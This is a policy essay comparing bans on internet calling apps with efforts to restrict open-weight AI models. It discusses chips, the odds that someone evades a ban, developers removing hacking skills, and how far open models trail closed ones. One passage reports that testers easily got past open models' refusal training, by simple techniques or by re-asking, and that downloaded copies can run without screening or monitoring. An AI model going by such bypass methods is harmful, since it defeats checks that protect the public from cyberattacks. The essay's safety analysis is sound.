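Bans on internet telephony and restrictions on open-weight models are both hard to enforce because people can copy software faster than a government can find the copies. But a copied model needs less outside help to work than a copied calling program does, and one person who evades the rules might do far more harm with a model. The works on AI cited below do not discuss telephony bans, so the parallels are inferences. The memory and evasion calculations are illustrations, not forecasts.

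### After the download

Users of a banned calling app have to evade the ban on every call, because the packets must cross a local provider's network. A government can therefore start blocking an app years after people installed it, as Russia did with WhatsApp.

Model weights need to cross the network only once. A 500-gigabyte file takes about 11 hours to download at 100 megabits a second, and its owner can then carry it on a disk. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and, without a signal, get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone. A network filter could not stop them because the phone sends no data.

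A ban on a calling app can also weaken the app for people who evade the ban, because the app becomes less useful as others leave it. A Russian with a good VPN can still open WhatsApp, but has fewer people to call there once friends and relatives have moved to MAX. An open-weight model works equally well however many people use it, so persuading most people to delete their copies does not make the remaining copies less useful.

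The best counterargument is that copies of a model become outdated. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, point out that people who have a model's weights but not its training data can adjust the model but cannot build its successor. Outsiders can continue developing an open-source program, as Apple did when it built an operating system from other people's published code. But nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2, an early open-weight model, into Llama 3. Users of open weights therefore depend on a developer for the next version, and a government may be able to regulate that developer.

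How much this helps depends on the type of danger. A model that can break into today's software becomes less useful to criminals as companies fix the flaws it can find. Instructions for making a virus do not go out of date in the same way, so a model that could give them would still be dangerous years later.

### The chips a large model needs

A call to an ordinary telephone needs a gateway, and a large model needs accelerators, the specialised chips that do its arithmetic. The chips have to hold the weights in memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up

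10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 500 gigabytes.

A common type of server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. The model fits on one of these servers, with 140 gigabytes left for the text it is processing. Storing the weights in 8 bits each is more precise but doubles the memory they need.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Servers at 4 bits | Servers at 8 bits |
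|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 30 billion | 15 GB | One chip is enough | One chip is enough |
| The example above | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 3 | 5 |

Few people own such a server, which is the argument for treating chips as a control point. The world's chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of global AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China.

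But a gateway for calls into Bangladesh has to connect to a Bangladeshi phone network, whereas a server can be anywhere. Someone who cannot buy eight chips can rent them abroad. At an assumed $3 an hour for each chip, eight would cost $576 a day. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips would not prevent this, because it covers only companies from China and certain other countries, and eight H100s are about 1 per cent of its limit.

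Restricting chips is therefore a much better way to control the training of new models than the running of existing ones. It also gives a government some control over businesses, because a company that serves thousands of customers needs many servers and probably has a contract with a cloud provider, but a criminal who needs one copy for a week is much harder to find.

Small models further weaken limits on access to large servers. Epoch AI, an American research group, found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models (the finding is collected in *Open-weight models*). If that continues, these limits would keep a given ability from ordinary computer owners for only about a year.

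Even some very large models can run without accelerators, though slowly. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only about 55 billion of them for each token, or piece of a word, that it produces. At 4 bits per weight, those 55 billion take up 27.5 gigabytes. A computer with enough ordinary memory to hold the whole model, and able to read 300 gigabytes a second, could produce at most about 11 tokens a second. That would be too slow for a business with many customers but fast enough for one person.

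Running costs are already low. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated attack on a company's network, allowing 100 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the least capable of the four, but its price is too low to deter anyone from using it.

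### When one evader is enough

A ban that protects revenue can tolerate some evasion. If callers responsible for 5 per cent of the revenue get round it, the phone company still keeps the other 95 per cent. A ban meant to prevent a catastrophe may fail because of one person. Suppose 100 actors want a dangerous model and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of evading the ban. The chance that at least one succeeds is

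1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰⁰ = 0.994, or 99.4 per cent.

To reduce the chance that at least one actor evades a ban to 10 per cent, the government would have to cut each actor's chance of evading it to about 0.1 per cent. No ban on internet telephony seems to have come close to that. On this view, the UAE's ban, which has served the phone companies well for two decades, would be useless as a guide to controlling AI.

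The calculation holds only if the actors' chances are independent, which they rarely are. If all 100 rely on the same workaround, and it has a 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that anybody evades the ban is only 5 per cent. Differences in skill have the opposite effect. If five of the actors are certain to evade the ban and the other 95 never could, the average is still 5 per cent, but someone always gets through. Any one evader can supply everyone else by sharing the file.

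An actor who gets the model must also take further steps to cause harm. The next table keeps the 100 actors and the 5 per cent chance of evasion but varies the chance that an actor who has the model causes a catastrophe.

| Chance that an actor with the model causes a catastrophe | Chance of at least one catastrophe without a ban | With a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 39% |
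| 1% | 63% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.5% |

In the last two rows, the ban prevents most of the danger even though someone almost certainly evades it. The ban is nearly useless only if having the model is enough to cause the catastrophe. But the table probably overstates the ban's benefit, because it leaves out any link between the ability to evade the ban and the ability to cause harm. A well-funded group is likely to be better at both.

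MacCarthy answers the objection that only criminals would have banned models by pointing out that people say the same about guns, and that governments have improved public safety by banning them anyway. The comparison is reasonable for harms that add up over many incidents, such as fraud or ordinary hacking, where stopping most offenders prevents most of the damage. It is weaker for engineered pandemics, because even a single one may be unacceptable.

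There is some evidence on how access leads to harm in hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker would still have to host the attack on a website and get people to visit it.

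Lambert had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 was about as capable, and more than a month after its weights came out, there was little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of newly disclosed software flaws, which some people called "Black October", followed. Lambert still mostly stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and now expected the software industry to go through an expensive period of adjustment.

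A quiet month is weak evidence of safety, since attackers may need more than a month and have good reason to hide what they do. But the October disclosures do not prove Lambert wrong, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and a rise in disclosures could mean they were getting ahead of attackers.

### Few developers, many users

Most bans on internet telephony targeted programs that foreign companies had made and people already had. A government could act earlier with AI, while the developer still has the only copy of the model. Lambert's lecture slides, *Open Language Models* (2026), list 18 key open-weight models released between February 2023 and August 2026. Eight companies made them, and two of those companies, Zhipu and Moonshot, made all four of the 2026 models.

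Supervising eight companies is much easier than supervising millions of users. The telephone cases support supervising companies, since the bans on calling apps that lasted depended on a few companies or machines that the state could control. But both companies behind the 2026 models are Chinese. The US government can deny them chips and American customers, but only the Chinese government can order them not to publish their models.

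Beijing may be willing to do something similar. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. It is unclear whether publishing a model's weights would count as an export under those rules, though it generally does not under American export law.

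Governments can more easily control developers in their own country, but rules for those developers could amount to a ban on open weights. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma cite a California bill, vetoed in 2024, with safety obligations that would have continued after a model's release. Developers cannot monitor or update copies on other people's machines, so no developer of an advanced open-weight model could have met those obligations. The paper contrasts this with open-source software, where governments restricted narrow categories such as strong encryption but never came close to a complete ban.

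Acting before release also requires getting the decision right the first time. When WhatsApp calls started working in the UAE in June 2017, they stopped again within hours, probably because the operators adjusted their filters. But a regulator that approves a model and discovers a dangerous ability a week later cannot take the weights back. It would have to test the model thoroughly beforehand, and even then testers can miss abilities that users later find.

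### What developers can remove

A developer can also make a model less dangerous before publishing it. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October 2026 and published as open weights on 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training that improves a model's performance on particular tasks. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

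The model also got better at hacking as this training increased. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including Linux. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

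| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model kept 83 per cent of the improvement over Kimi K3, and anyone who wanted the missing ability could use DeepSeek's model instead. Moonshot aimed only to avoid publishing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and by its own figures it succeeded.

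Hacking is probably one of the hardest abilities to remove, because finding a flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it. Knowledge of dangerous viruses is easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with conventional safeguards, and their other abilities did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a request.

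Those models had 6.9 billion weights, about a four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3, so the results may not hold for the largest models. A larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from the rest of its training data. A determined group could also train it on more than 300 million tokens, although that would take more chips and skill than running a copy.

Filtering at least changes the weights, and so affects every copy, while many other safeguards do not. Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Someone running a downloaded copy can omit the screening and monitoring, leaving only the refusal training.

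That training has not been much of an obstacle. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the test, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but government testers had similar results with other open-weight models. AISI got round DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks.

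The closest parallel in telephony to Moonshot's removal is TOM-Skype, the Chinese version of Skype that TOM Online altered before distributing it. The alteration worked as long as most people used the version they were offered. A business looking for a programming assistant will probably use K3.1 Pro as offered, but a hacker will look for whichever model has had the least removed. Removal by one developer therefore protects little unless the others do it too.

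### What a few months can buy

Restrictions that cannot keep an ability from spreading might still delay it. Estimates of how far open-weight models are behind closed ones vary with the ability and the method. The most recent, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), takes an open-weight model's score on a broad index of abilities and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) compares models on hacking and related skills.

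| Source and date | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |

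The gap between open-weight and closed models grows each day that passes without a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. By 3 December, 29 days later, it was 93 days behind. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

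A small gap in general ability can also come with a larger gap in hacking ability. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind by Raschka's measure when its weights came out. In the government tests, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

These estimates measure the time between public releases. Laboratories may have had equally good private models earlier, as Raschka notes, so the real lead could be longer. The measured gap would also shrink if American companies held back their best models for longer, even if open-weight developers were no faster. None of the estimates shows how much of the gap is due to government controls, and open-weight developers might have been behind without them.

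The best evidence on how useful the extra time is comes from April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone.

The best open-weight model AISI had tested by July matched closed models from before Mythos Preview, so defenders still had some weeks left. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature in arguing in June that open-weight models had already made the dispute over who should have access to Mythos irrelevant.

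But finding a flaw protects users only once someone has written a fix and they have installed it. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that were already public, but had not yet reached users, to work out where to look. A delay therefore helps only if companies use it to get fixes onto people's machines, and they may have to do that much faster than they are used to.

A ban on internet telephony protected phone companies' revenue for as long as it lasted, even if they did nothing new. But delaying a dangerous open-weight model by six months does little good if nobody uses the time to prepare.

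Planning around a particular delay is also risky. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027. A company that had relied on that forecast and scheduled its repairs for the end of 2026 would have been late. But K3's hacking results were weaker, so the mistake would have mattered less for security than the headlines suggested.

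Some developers have delayed releases voluntarily. A researcher at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told reporters that Zhipu seemed to be the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as a reason for publishing weights later. Zhipu still released GLM-5.3's weights within weeks, so the practical benefit was probably small. But a regulator could make such a delay compulsory and require the developer to give defenders access in the meantime. The government would then only need to make a few developers wait, rather than stop people from using a published model.

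### What lawful users would lose

Bans on internet calls angered millions of people who only wanted to call their families cheaply. They paid for VPNs, learned to use them and, in Morocco, organised a boycott. A ban on all Chinese open-weight models would also mainly affect lawful users, who would have good reasons to evade it.

One reason is price. For tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, AISI estimated an average cost of $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2 at the developers' advertised prices. In another comparison, the figures were $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about a 45th as much.

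Other advantages do not depend on price. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so confidential records never leave the building. The model's developer cannot withdraw it or change how it behaves. Researchers who study how models work internally also need the weights, and AISI uses them for some of its safety research. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

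A substitute would reduce these losses, as approved calling apps did in the UAE. By Raschka's measure, an American business that replaced K3.1 Pro with Ergo on 3 December would have fallen 84 days further behind the best closed models but kept most of the other advantages of open weights. But Amazon published Ergo only on 1 December, so a ban in July, when officials were discussing one, would have left businesses without it.

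A narrower rule, covering only models that fail a test for dangerous abilities, should meet much less resistance than a ban on internet telephony. People evaded the telephony bans to make cheap calls, which were exactly what governments were trying to stop. Few businesses want a model that can design a virus, and most would accept one without that ability if it were otherwise as good.

This is harder to achieve with hacking, because programmers want many of the same skills. K3.1 Pro is some evidence that a developer can remove some hacking ability and still have a good programming model. It scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI programming agents, compared with 66.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It is unknown whether the removal made the model less useful to lawful programmers, because Moonshot's published comparison of the two versions covers only hacking.
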